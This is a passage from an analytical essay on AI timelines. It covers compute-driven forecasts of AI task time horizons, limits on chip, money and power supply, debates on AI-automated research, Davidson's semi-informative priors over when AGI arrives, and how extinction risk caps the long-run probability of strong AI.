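Y is the time horizon, C is the compute a developer uses for training, and A measures how much further better algorithms make that compute go. F turns effective compute into a time horizon, and the model does not specify F's form at first. The equation for algorithms comes from the economics of ideas. In it, the speed of algorithmic progress, dA/dt, depends on E, the compute researchers use for experiments. The number λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Both are positive.

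The main result follows in four steps:

1. The growth rate of the time horizon equals γ × (growth rate of C + growth rate of A), where γ is the percentage gain in the horizon from 1% more effective compute.
2. Dividing the equation for algorithms by A shows that their growth rate is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If algorithms run ahead of the experiments, the denominator grows faster than the numerator and progress slows. If they fall behind, it speeds up. Their growth rate therefore settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that at recent rates half of this adjustment takes only months.
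3. If training and experiments each take a fixed share of a developer's research compute, the growth rate of the horizon is γ × (1 + λ/β) times the growth rate of that compute.
4. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates. This is possible only if γ was steady too.

If γ stays the same, time horizons grow in proportion to compute. Halving the growth rate of compute, for example from quadrupling every year to doubling every year, also halves the growth rate of the horizon. If compute stopped growing, the model would still allow progress, because researchers could keep running experiments on the machines they had. The horizon would keep growing without reaching an upper limit, but its growth rate would gradually fall towards zero.

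Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developer trained models of different sizes with nearly the same algorithms. If γ is constant, plotting the logarithm of the horizon against the logarithm of training compute should give a straight line, with the same slope for both families. They ran METR's tasks on the Llama models, less carefully than METR usually does, and otherwise inferred horizons from scores on other tests. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation within the groups they compared, and about 95% after they allowed for inefficient use of compute in training some models.

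However, the line bent slightly downwards at the top, which may mean that extra compute helps less as models get larger. Whitfill and colleagues call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive, since it comes from only two families. When they let γ fall as compute grows in their forecast, the delay to week-long tasks rose from two years to seven.

The main forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute up to 2030, as reported by The Information. Under these projections, compute grows at roughly its old rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI then reaches 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if the past trend simply continued. For 80% reliability on these tasks, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown.

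The date of 2033 already looks too late. By METR's November 2026 figures, the best models can already do tasks that take a person a working week, and a working month is only two doublings further. Those doublings would take about seven months at the current pace, or a little over a year at the pace on which Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast. Their model fits this roughly twofold speedup only if the growth rate of compute has also doubled, and estimates for 2026 show no such increase. Either something besides compute has become more important, such as better training methods or help from AI itself, or the current pace is temporary.

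These results matter more for what they imply about a slowdown in spending than for their exact dates. If a developer whose compute had quadrupled every year stopped raising its budget, and chips kept becoming about 30% more cost-effective each year, its compute would eventually grow by only about 30% a year. On this model, a time horizon that had doubled every seven months would then take about three years to double.

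### How close the limits are

The companies that run the largest data centres will spend nearly $700 billion on AI in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects more than $1 trillion for 2027. This spending has been growing by about 70% a year, and five more years at that rate would bring it to about $14 trillion in 2032, roughly an eighth of what the world now produces.

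Companies would run short of their own cash long before that. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a June 2026 estimate that the combined investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. Companies can borrow or raise money from investors, but lenders and investors will want evidence of future profits. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projected that, on current trends, the largest models of 2030 would require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, and judged that this could make sense if AI could automate a significant part of the economy's work. Wiblin thinks the next step might be a single model costing $1 trillion or even $10 trillion to train, which is a lot to risk on a product that has not yet replaced human labour on a massive scale.

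The computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

The leading developers have been growing faster than that by taking a larger share of the world's supply. Anthropic's spending on compute has been rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the two companies together used only 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so their share can still grow. But if they started with 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five.

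Once AI companies have taken over the existing chips that others use, their compute can grow only as fast as the world makes new ones. To keep quadrupling its compute, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. It does not predict that growth in compute will suddenly stop in 2029, since even constant investment would add to the stock of chips for years.

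Developers have also increased compute by training each model for longer, which accounts for about a third of the increase since 2018, but this source of growth may end soon. Epoch AI estimates that training runs would reach about nine months around 2027, and that longer runs are not worthwhile because developers would get better results by waiting for improved chips and algorithms. Developers could instead use more chips at once, but they would have to buy them.

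Larger projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* guesses that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between the decision to invest and a working data centre. On the 2025 trend, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but the longer construction times would delay that to around 2035. A company can soften the effect by devoting more of its chips to training, so its largest models might keep growing for a while after growth in its total compute slows.

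Electricity may limit the growth of AI computing sooner than money does. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), the International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that the world's data centres would double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI responsible for about three quarters of the increase. The agency says growth is being held back by slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, companies have planned far more data centres than the grids can now support.

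Under that projection, AI would use about 375 extra terawatt-hours a year, enough to run 43 gigawatts of equipment continuously. OpenAI alone had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, after tripling its capacity two years in a row. If it kept tripling, it would have about 51 gigawatts at the end of 2028, more than the agency expects the whole AI industry to add by 2030. Either the projection is much too low or OpenAI will have to expand more slowly within about two years. More efficient chips would still let its computing power grow faster than its electricity use.

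These figures broadly support Todd's dates for the slowdown, but they do not show that strong AI will still be out of reach when the slowdown comes. AI in late 2026 is considerably more capable than he could assume in April 2025, so the industry may need less further growth than he thought.

### What could keep progress going

In their main model, Whitfill and colleagues assume that only compute limits the search for better algorithms, so adding researchers, human or artificial, makes no difference. This rules out what they call a software-only singularity, in which AI systems find better algorithms, these yield better AI researchers, and the process sustains itself without extra chips. They say that the assumption is contestable and that their forecasts hold only until such an acceleration begins. If it did begin, progress could speed up just as chip supply slowed, and the yearly chance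 of strong AI would rise instead of falling.

The process could sustain itself if doubling research effort, with the same number of chips, makes the algorithms at least twice as good. The same chips could then run twice as many AI researchers, and the cycle would repeat until it met some other limit. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports that estimates from past research don't settle whether the gain is that large, but that there is a good chance it is. It also cites Davidson's estimate that such a process would most likely compress three years of AI progress into one.

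Todd has since become more confident that the gain is large enough. In a 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours, he pointed out that the AI research workforce had been growing by 30% or 40% a year while algorithmic efficiency tripled each year. If that improvement was due entirely to the researchers, each doubling of their number made algorithms about twelve times as efficient, far more than the process needs.

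But the researchers also had much more compute for their experiments each year. Suppose that compute quadrupled annually and caused all of the improvement in algorithms. Then each doubling of compute improved algorithms only about 1.7-fold, and extra researchers contributed nothing. The same history is therefore consistent with a self-sustaining acceleration being either possible or impossible, depending on whether researchers or compute caused the improvement. Since the two grew together, their effects are hard to separate.

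In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues use earlier estimates for OpenAI to account for both compute and research staff. Halving the growth of compute then reduces the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%, if staff numbers keep growing as before. On the same estimates, doubling the research staff without adding chips would eventually make algorithms about 55% better. Because this is less than a doubling, each round of AI improving AI would be smaller than the last. The estimates are rough and are based on human staff. AI researchers who chose much better experiments would get more from the same chips.

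Wiblin is similarly unsure. He thinks that if Anthropic replaced all its staff with AI, its research might go only twice as fast, or it might go ten or twenty times as fast. Anthropic's research team grew from tens of people to thousands without radically speeding up its progress. He thinks more researchers would mostly make compute an even tighter constraint.

Growth in compute could also slow before AI can substantially speed up AI research. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, extrapolated the trend at the time in the length of tasks AI can complete, and estimated that AI would reliably complete month-long tasks in about four years. AI might then start to speed up AI research substantially, but growth in compute would probably start slowing at about the same time. If the slowdown came first, researchers would have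 to build the first AI that is good at AI research while compute was growing more slowly.

Growing revenue could also postpone the limits, even without AI doing research. Todd explained in the 80,000 Hours interview that if AI companies multiply their revenue by five, they can spend five times as much on chips. If the next generation of chips is also twice as efficient, they get ten times the compute, and recently ten times the compute has brought in about ten times the revenue. By May 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year, and Wiblin judged that it and OpenAI were on course for a combined annual rate of more than $200 billion by the end of the year.

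The least reliable step is turning money into chips. The number of machines that print advanced chips is growing by only about 20% a year, according to Wiblin. Between December 2025 and July 2026, the price of renting an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, rose by about half, although many better chips had come out since. When supply cannot keep up, companies spend part of their extra revenue outbidding one another for the same chips, so total compute grows more slowly than spending.

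The customers who bring in revenue also need compute, and chips that serve them are not available for training and experiments. Epoch AI estimates that in the spring of 2026 demand for AI output was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to supply it was growing only three- or fourfold. High profits should eventually pay for more factories, so this reply is stronger over ten or twenty years than it is for 2030.

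Both replies change the early years of the forecast more than the later ones. A person who expects AI-driven research or fast-growing revenue to lead to strong AI soon should raise the 8% in the example. The 1% applies only if strong AI has not come within five years, and in most such futures these processes have turned out weaker than their supporters hoped. They could also work but take longer, for instance because chip factories take years to build. The high yearly chances would then extend into the 2030s.

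Todd's more recent view allows for that. In the interview he described three possible futures. If people at the leading companies are right, AI will be able to do AI research within a couple of years, and AGI may follow between 2028 and 2030. If they have underestimated the obstacles, slower growth in compute could delay automated AI research until the early 2030s. If current methods stop producing gains and further growth becomes too expensive, progress could plateau for several decades.

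Escaping such a plateau would probably require a method that needs less compute. The human brain is evidence that one exists, since it runs on about as much power as a dim light bulb. So far, AI developers have also found a new way to improve their systems each time an old one brought smaller gains as they scaled it up. Wiblin describes how they first trained ever larger models to predict text, then used human feedback to make the models helpful, and then trained them to reason and gave them more time to think.

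Most of those approaches worked because developers could put ten, a hundred or a thousand times more compute into them. After 2030, a new method would have to bring large gains without such an increase, or developers would have to wait until chips were cheap enough. Cheaper chips could also eventually let a university or a small company run experiments that only the largest laboratories can afford now. The yearly chance could then rise again decades after its first peak, in which case the 1% in the example would be too low for the later years.

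## What decades without success imply about the years ahead

AI researchers have been trying to build strong AI since 1956 and, on a demanding definition, have not succeeded. That record implies different things for the coming decades depending on how one converts years of failure into a probability. Davidson's March 2021 report is the most detailed attempt to do this. He imagines someone who has been isolated since 1956 and has learned only how much time, staff and compute AI research used each year, and that nobody had yet built AGI. He then asks what probabilities that person should have given in 2021 for AGI arriving in the coming decades.

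The exercise leaves out current AI capabilities by design, so its numbers are a historical forecast and not an estimate for today. But it separates the doubt people had before anyone tried to build strong AI from the doubt they gained by watching attempts fail. People usually treat the two as one.

### Laplace's rule

Pierre-Simon Laplace illustrated his rule of succession with the sunrise. Suppose you know only that the sun has risen on each of N days. Laplace assumed that every day has the same unknown chance of a sunrise, and that before the first day every value of that chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The probability of a sunrise tomorrow is then (N + 1)/(N + 2). You get the same number by adding two imaginary days, one with a sunrise and one without, and taking the share of all days that had a sunrise.

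The rule treats each year of AI research without success as a repeat of the same event, and so puts the chance of success at 1/66 for the next year and about 20% by 2036. In general, it gives even odds that something will last about as long again as it already has. Davidson distrusts this reasoning. By the same logic, a building that went up a month ago has an even chance of coming down within another month, but we know that buildings usually last longer.

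Laplace's rule gives AI research a 50% chance of success in its first year and a 91% chance within ten years. Counting in months instead of years raises the ten-year figure to 99%. The choice of unit matters much less later on, since 64 failed years and 768 failed months both give about a 20% chance of success in the next 16 years. The excessive early optimism is the bigger problem, because some of it remains in the forecast after 64 failed years. People knew in 1956 that ambitious research projects rarely succeed right away, and Laplace's rule leaves that knowledge out.

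### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson keeps the repeated trials but lets the user choose four things that Laplace's rule fixes:

- **The first-trial probability.** This is the chance of success one would have given the first trial before seeing any fail. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2.
- **The number of virtual successes.** These are imaginary successes that one adds to the record before it begins, like Laplace's extra sunrise. The more there are, the more slowly failures change one's mind.
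- **The start date.** Only failures after this date count as evidence.
- **The definition of a trial.** It can be a calendar year, or a certain amount of research or compute.

If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds after n failures is:

1 / (N + n/v)

The first-trial probability has the largest effect on the result, and he sets it by comparing AGI with other ambitious goals. He thinks the most relevant comparison is with technologies that established scientific fields have set out to build. He lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years to complete. Because the list leaves out failures, he suggests a conservative estimate of a 25% chance of AGI in the first hundred years of effort, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of about 1/300.

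His other comparisons mostly give similar estimates. Developments that transform work and society are rare, and AGI would be one of them, so he puts its yearly chance below 1/130. Well-known mathematical conjectures have had about a 1/170 chance of being resolved in each year of research, though he doubts that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI. He settles on a yearly chance of 1/300 for AGI, with a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. He calls all these arguments fairly weak and says a reasonable estimate could differ from his by a factor of three or more.

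He prefers to use between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes. Suppose the chance of success in the first year is 1/100, and a hundred years of work then fail. With 1 virtual success, the yearly chance falls to 1/200, which seems a sensible response to a moderately surprising run of failures. With 10 it falls only to 1/110, and with 0.1 it falls to 1/1100.

As the number of virtual successes grows, the yearly chance approaches a constant, which is what the simplest argument from time assumes. Someone who keeps the yearly chance at 1/300 whatever happens would have to be so sure how hard strong AI is that even 10,000 years of failure would not change their estimate. Anyone less sure should lower their estimate as failures accumulate.

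### Why the probability reaches one so slowly

With a first-trial probability of 1/300, one virtual success and a start in 1956, the chance of success after n failed years is 1/(300 + n). In 2020, after 64 failures, it was 1/364. The chance that the next 16 years all fail is then:

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379 ≈ 0.958

Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, so only the first numerator and the last denominator remain. The probability of AGI by 2036 is therefore about 4%.

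The same cancellation gives a chance of 299/(299 + n) that all of the first n years fail. This falls toward zero as n grows, so the cumulative probability of success tends to one, as defenders of the argument from time say. But it takes about 300 years to reach 50%, 2,700 years to reach 90% and almost 30,000 to reach 99%. After 64 failed years, the probability of success in the next 300 years should be about 45%. That is substantial, but far from the near certainty within centuries that they usually claim.

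Using half a virtual success instead of one raises the chance of no AGI after 10,000 years of effort from 3% to 12%. The number of virtual successes hardly affects the forecast for 2036, but it matters a great deal for forecasts of the very long run.

### How much a failed year should count

Davidson explains the effect of failure with an example about rain. A traveller arrives in an unfamiliar country and sees no rain for ten days. If she began by giving each day a 1/2 chance of rain, she should now lower it to 1/12. If she began with 1/50, she should lower it only to 1/60. The ten dry days change her estimate much more if it started high.

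Someone who gave AGI a yearly chance of 1/1000 in 1956 should have lowered it to 1/1064 by 2020, after 64 years without success. That person would put the chance of AGI by 2036 at only 1.5%, almost entirely because the starting estimate was so low. With a starting estimate of 1/100, the chance by 2036 is about 9%, and the years of failure have lowered it much more.

This weakens the common argument that success must be far off because people have tried for decades and failed. In this framework, the record of failure alone cannot push the probability of AGI by 2036 much below 5%. Moving the start date back does not change that by much, because technology changed so slowly in most earlier years that they were hardly attempts at AGI. Starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have wanted to automate their work since then, would add almost 7,000 failed years. But if each year is weighted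 by population, economic growth or technological progress, everything before 1956 amounts to between about 140 and 220 modern years. Even someone who began with Laplace's 1/2 would then forecast 5% to 7%.

A later start date raises the forecast. Davidson considers starting in 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy as much computing power as a human brain may have. If nobody could have built AGI before then, the earlier failures are little evidence about the chances now. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, starting in 2000 raises the probability of AGI by 2036 from about 9% to 12%.

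### Counting research instead of years

A calendar year is a crude measure of effort, since far more people work on AI now than in 1956. One could instead count each year of one researcher's work as a trial, but Davidson rejects this because it ignores diminishing returns. He starts from an equation of the kind that Whitfill and colleagues later used:

dA/dt = δ × L × A^φ

Here A is the level of AI technology, L is the number of researchers, δ is a constant, and φ measures how past progress affects the productivity of new research. If φ is below one, as evidence from other fields suggests, A grows as a fixed power of the total research done so far. For example, if φ is one half, A grows as the square of total research, so each 1% increase in total research improves the technology by about 2%, however many researchers that increase requires.

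He also assumes that each 1% improvement in the technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. It follows that each 1% increase in total research also has the same chance, so he counts each such increase as one trial. As long as research grows at a steady percentage rate, every year contains the same number of trials.

The number of trials in a year depends on how fast the field grows. He treats as typical the 4.3% average annual growth of research staff in the United States from 1930 to 2014, and estimates that AI research has grown by about 11% a year. Each year of AI research then counts as about two and a half typical years. This turns the 16 years to 2036 into about 40, which raises the chance of success, and the 64 failed years into about 159, which lowers it by less. The resulting probability of AGI by 2036 is 8%, twice the result from counting calendar years.

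The long run looks very different under this definition, because the number of researchers cannot grow faster than the population forever. Davidson calculated what would happen if the number of researchers grew until 2100 and then stayed constant.

| Years of effort since 1956 | Cumulative probability, counting calendar years | Counting research, with 4.3% growth until 2100 | Counting research, with 12.9% growth until 2100 |
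|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 33% | 33% | 60% |
| 300 | 50% | 40% | 65% |
| 1,200 | 80% | 44% | 66% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 49% | 68% |
| 1.2 million | Over 99.9% | 59% | 72% |

The calculation assumes that people continue the largest research effort in history for more than a million years, yet the cumulative probability rises only from 33% to 59% in the slower-growing case. A constant workforce takes ever longer to add another 1% to the total research done, so almost 10,000 years at a constant size add about as many trials as 145 years of growth at 4.3%.

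The probability still tends to one in theory, but in practice it levels off at a value that depends mostly on how much research grows before the plateau. This is a serious objection to the claim that undiminished effort makes strong AI nearly certain, though it rests on the assumption that progress depends on percentage increases in research. If each absolute amount of research had the same chance of success, a constant workforce would complete the same number of trials every year. Davidson thinks that assuming this would make people too confident about how much research AGI needs, given that their uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude.

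### Counting compute

If a trial is defined as a 1% increase in the compute used for the largest AI system so far, any limit on the growth of compute also limits the cumulative probability of strong AI.

Davidson chooses a first-trial probability for compute by comparing the value of compute with that of research. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given score on ImageNet 44-fold in seven years, equivalent to about five and a half doublings of compute. Total AI research roughly doubled in that time, so he treats one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of compute. GPT-3, the largest system in 2020, had cost about $4.6 million to train. If the largest training run in 2036 cost $100 million and compute was a hundred times cheaper, the probability of AGI by then would be 7%, or 13% if the run cost $100 billion.

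He also tries some speculative comparisons with biology. In one, he assumes an even chance of AGI by the time developers use as much compute as a human brain does in its first 30 years, which he puts at about 10²⁴ operations. In another, the even chance comes when they use as much as all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, about 10⁴¹ operations. The second comparison gives a 17% chance of AGI by 2036 and the first gives 12%, even though the second requires far more compute.

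This is again because of how the failures count. Under the evolutionary assumption, he starts counting only when developers first use about 10²¹ operations, enough to run a brain for two weeks, because he assumes success is impossible before that. AI passed this point only shortly before 2020, so there were few failures to learn from. Under the childhood comparison, which he starts in 1956, success by 2020 was about as likely as not, so the lack of success counts heavily against that comparison. His overall figure for trials defined by compute is 15%.

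### The results, and the chance that AGI is impossible

To combine these approaches, Davidson gives each an initial weight and then adjusts the weights for the failure to build AGI by 2020. Approaches that gave success by then a high probability lose weight to those that gave it a low one. Suppose a person gives equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. After 64 years without success, the weights become about 7%, 36% and 56%, which lowers the forecast for 2036 from 9.5% to 5.4%.

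His central case gives 30% initial weight each to calendar years, research and compute, and the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability for a calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Initial weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Probability of AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| Probability of AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

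Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated explanation of the method, adds central-case probabilities of about 6% by 2030 and 11% by 2050. The probability rises by 8 percentage points in the 16 years to 2036, but by only 12 in the 64 years after that. Most of this slowdown comes from Davidson's assumption that research and spending grow more slowly after 2036, and less of it comes from the accumulating failures.

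A simpler argument gives a lower bound on the probability of AGI. In a summary for Open Philanthropy, Davidson recommends assigning at least a 5% probability to AGI within the first 50 years of effort, since research fields often reach very ambitious goals within decades. Under his method, that implies a probability of at least 1% by 2036 and at least 7% by 2100.

The weight on impossibility grows with each failure, and counting cases shows by how much. Suppose a person begins with a 20% probability that strong AI is impossible and thinks that otherwise it has a constant 2% chance each year. Picture this as 1,000 possible worlds:

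1. At the start, strong AI is impossible in 200 worlds and possible in 800.
2. After 50 years, somebody has built it in 509 of the 800. In the other 291, people have been unlucky so far.
3. A person who has seen 50 failures must be in one of those 291 worlds or in one of the 200 where success is impossible.
4. The probability that strong AI is impossible is now 200 out of 491, or 41%.

The chance of success in the next decade has meanwhile fallen from 15% to 11%, and the ceiling from 80% to 59%.

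The cumulative probability of success, judged from the start, still rises from 51% by year 50 to 56% by year 60. The extra 5.3 percentage points come from the 49% of cases in which the first 50 years bring no success, so the chance of success in the sixth decade, given that earlier failure, is 5.3 out of 49, or 11%. A longer deadline increases the chance of success, but learning that a deadline has passed without success reduces it.

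Repeated failure raises the probability that AGI is impossible, and the size of the increase depends on how soon one expected success. Davidson starts with a 20% probability that AGI is impossible, then updates on 64 failures. If the chance of success in the first year, assuming AGI is possible, was 1/300, the probability of impossibility rises only to 23%. At 1/100 it reaches 29%, and at 1/10 it reaches 67%. A very optimistic starting point can therefore produce a lower forecast than a moderate one. The forecast for 2036 is 7.9% at 1/50 but 5.9% at 1/10, because the failures are hard to explain if AGI is both possible and easy.

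### Objections

The assumption of independent trials is unrealistic, because research builds on earlier research and nobody could have built AGI in 1957. In his reply to two of his reviewers, the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, Davidson agrees that the early probabilities are too high. He tested versions in which AGI requires several separate achievements, which makes success very unlikely at first. When he kept the probability of AGI within a hundred years the same, the forecast for 2036 rose from 4.2% to between 5% and 7%. He concludes that the choice of inputs matters far more than the choice of model, and that other reasonable models would change his result by less than a factor of two, though he admits that his argument for this is not conclusive.

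These versions assume that nobody knows how many achievements remain. In an appendix, Davidson shows how much such knowledge could matter. Suppose three independent parts of AGI are still missing, and Laplace's rule applies to each after 64 failed years. The probability of completing all three by 2036 is then 0.8%, compared with 20% for a single missing part. By 2120 it is 22%, compared with 61%. Needing three parts instead of one therefore reduces the near-term chance 25-fold, but the hundred-year chance less than threefold. This supports the intuition that a longer period makes up for a lot of difficulty, although the calculation assumes that success with one part is no evidence about the others.

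Another reviewer objected to expressing such deep uncertainty as a single probability. You would give heads a 50% chance both for a coin you know is fair and for a coin you know nothing about, but you should be much more confident in the first figure. The reviewer also worried about events that would change the chance of success in ways the model cannot account for, such as a government hostile to AI research, or one country attacking another to stop it from building AGI first. Davidson replied that the report probably leaves out considerations nobody has thought of, and that readers should treat it as one perspective. That seems right, and such omissions matter more for forecasts over centuries than for the 16 years he concentrated on.

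Hanson's *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020) contrasts papers that state their assumptions at the start with papers that make readers search for them. Readers of Davidson's report have to search for an important one, the typical growth rate of research. If research in a typical field grows by 8.6% a year instead of 4.3%, the growth of AI research is less unusual, and the estimated probability of AGI by 2036 based on the amount of research falls from 8% to 5%.

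A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, the same explanation as posted on the forum LessWrong, went further and called the method "useless", because there is no clear first trial and so no sensible probability for it. This is fair if one takes the first trial literally. But with one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/300 is the same assumption as a 25% chance of AGI within a hundred years, which is a more natural way to understand the number. People can disagree about whether 25% is right without deciding what happened in the first trial.

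Another possible worry is that the method gives hopeless projects too high a chance of success. People have tried for centuries to turn lead into gold cheaply, and it would be strange to give them a few per cent chance of succeeding in the next 16 years. Davidson answers that the inputs would be different. Alchemy has a much longer record of failure, hardly anyone works on it now, and there is more reason to think it impossible, whereas human brains show that general intelligence can exist. This answer is convincing, but the formula would still give a sensible-looking number for almost any project, and the quality of that number depends on the judgments used to choose the inputs.

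### What progress since 2021 changes

The method records only whether AGI exists. A year in which AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis would count as a failure, just like a year in which no program could hold a conversation. By the end of 2026 there will have been 70 failed years. If it counts calendar years, the method will then give a 4.2% chance of AGI in the following 16 years, the same to one decimal place as in 2020. Yet between 2022 and 2026 the longest time horizon that METR measured grew from seconds to about a working week.

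Davidson calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, his central probability of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. The drop follows from his assumptions, because the deadline is closer and there have been more failures. But the evidence from those years supported a higher probability, so the drop is clearly wrong as a description of what a well-informed person should have learned from them.

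*Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, Tom Davidson's summary for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), describes his result as a starting point to raise or lower in light of more specific evidence. In the full report, he says the method is not useful when the evidence it leaves out is reliable and informative enough. For example, nobody should use it to predict when the next iPhone will be released if Apple has already announced the date.

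In 2021 he thought the state of AI was a reason to go below his forecast for the next few years, because systems were nowhere near being able to run a company, write a novel or conduct scientific research. The evidence on these tasks is now mixed, though on balance it is a reason to go above the forecast. AI systems still run small businesses badly, but they do much of the engineering in AI research and have helped to solve famous mathematical problems.

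How far to raise the probability of AGI depends on how much more likely the progress since 2021 would be if AGI were close than if it were not. Someone who starts with a 5% chance of AGI in the next ten years would raise it to 14% if the progress is three times as likely when AGI is close, to 34% if it is ten times as likely, and to 61% if it is thirty times as likely. Nobody can calculate that ratio, and people who read the same benchmarks disagree about it. The ratio is probably a larger source of disagreement today than any of Davidson's four inputs.

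His analysis is still relevant to people who now expect success soon, because people learn most from failure when they did not expect it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% probability that strong AI is impossible and, if it is possible, a 10% chance of success each year. They should put the chance of success in the next ten years at 59%. If those years pass without success, their probability that strong AI is impossible should rise from 10% to 24%. With Davidson's central inputs, and counting time in calendar years, the same increase would take about 560 years of failure.

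## What could end development for good

The argument from time counts each extra year as another chance to build strong AI, but each year could also bring a permanent stop, an event that ends AI development for good. Bostrom notes that the cumulative probability of human extinction, like that of strong AI, can only rise with time. Chalmers made his argument conditional on the absence of such defeaters, so an estimate of how likely people are to build strong AI must also account for the chance that one occurs.

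### Which comes first

Suppose that in every year while research continues, there is a chance h that somebody builds strong AI and a chance s of a permanent stop. If neither happens, the next year begins with the same odds. Let P be the probability that strong AI ever arrives. It can arrive this year, with probability h. Or the year can pass without either event, with probability 1 − h − s, and the chance of eventual success is then still P:

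P = h + (1 − h − s) × P

Solving for P gives:

P = h / (h + s)

If each year brings a 2% chance of success (h) and a 1% chance of a permanent stop (s), the probability P that strong AI ever arrives is two thirds. The probability that it arrives by year n is P × (1 − (1 − h − s)ⁿ), which is 18% after 10 years, 52% after 50 and 63% after 100. Without permanent stops, the probabilities are 18%, 64% and 87%. The risk of a permanent stop can therefore reduce the long-run probability by a third while hardly changing a ten-year forecast.

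The ceiling depends only on the ratio between the two rates.

| Yearly chance of strong AI | Permanent stop: 1% a year | 0.1% a year | 0.01% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 67% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 0.2% | 17% | 67% | 95% |

Harder research delays strong AI. If something could permanently stop development, harder research also lowers the chance of ever building strong AI, because people have to avoid disaster for longer. Someone who puts the yearly chance of success at 2% and the eventual probability at 99% must believe that the yearly chance of a permanent stop is less than about 1 in 5,000. That belief is about war, disease and politics, so evidence about AI can't support it.

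The rates may change over time. Bostrom describes the view that the next few centuries are a critical phase, after which extinction becomes much less likely, perhaps because people have founded self-sustaining colonies in space. Suppose the risk of a permanent stop is 1% a year for one century and then disappears. If the yearly chance of strong AI is 2%, this raises the ceiling only from 67% to 68%, because either strong AI or a permanent stop has almost certainly happened by the end of the century. If the yearly chance is 0.2%, the ceiling rises from 17% to 42%. A later drop in risk therefore matters mostly if strong AI is very difficult.

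### Interruptions

A temporary stop delays strong AI, but if nothing can end research for good, the ceiling on its probability is still 100%. This holds even if the stop lasts a thousand years, because people later resume research with the same yearly chance of success.

That changes if a permanent stop can happen during the interruption. If people halt research for 20 years while the 1% yearly risk continues, there is an 18% chance that they never get to resume, and the ceiling falls from 67% to 55%. Whether the risk would continue depends on where it comes from. An asteroid is as likely to hit during a moratorium as at any other time, while a war over who controls AI might be less likely.

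People who want a pause generally hope to make the years after it safer. If the 20 years of preparation halved the risk from then on, the ceiling would be 65%, close to its original value. A pause could also turn into a permanent ban. A 10% chance of that would lower the ceiling by a tenth of its value.

### Extinction and collapse

Most disasters that people worry about would interrupt AI research rather than end it. Bostrom thinks an all-out nuclear war between Russia and the United States would be unlikely to cause extinction. He says a disease that killed everyone it infected could still leave survivors, even with 95% of the world's population dead, if some groups isolated themselves in time. He finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse that would leave survivors permanently unable to rebuild civilisation.

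That seems right about civilisation in general, though the rebuilders might take much longer to reach today's level because earlier generations have already used much of the coal and oil that is easy to extract. But survivors would have books, scrap metal and the knowledge that computers are possible. A delay of a few thousand years would make a prediction of strong AI "within centuries" false, but not a prediction that it will come eventually.

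Extinction would end development for good, but natural causes probably contribute little to the risk. Bostrom points out that humans have survived volcanic eruptions and meteorites for tens of thousands of years, and he expects the greatest dangers to come from new technology, such as engineered viruses. He cites the philosopher John Leslie, who put the probability that humanity fails to survive the next five centuries at 30%, and the astronomer Martin Rees, who gave humanity no better than even odds of surviving this century. Spread evenly over the years, those risks are about 0.07% and 0.7% a year. If strong AI has a 2% chance of arriving each year, the probability that it ever arrives is at most about 97% using Leslie's estimate and 74% using Rees's.

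Both estimates are only informed guesses. Bostrom suspects publication bias, since scholars who think the threats are severe are more likely to write books about them. The estimates, like his own figure of 25% for existential disaster, may also include disasters caused by strong AI.

### Ten steps by 2043

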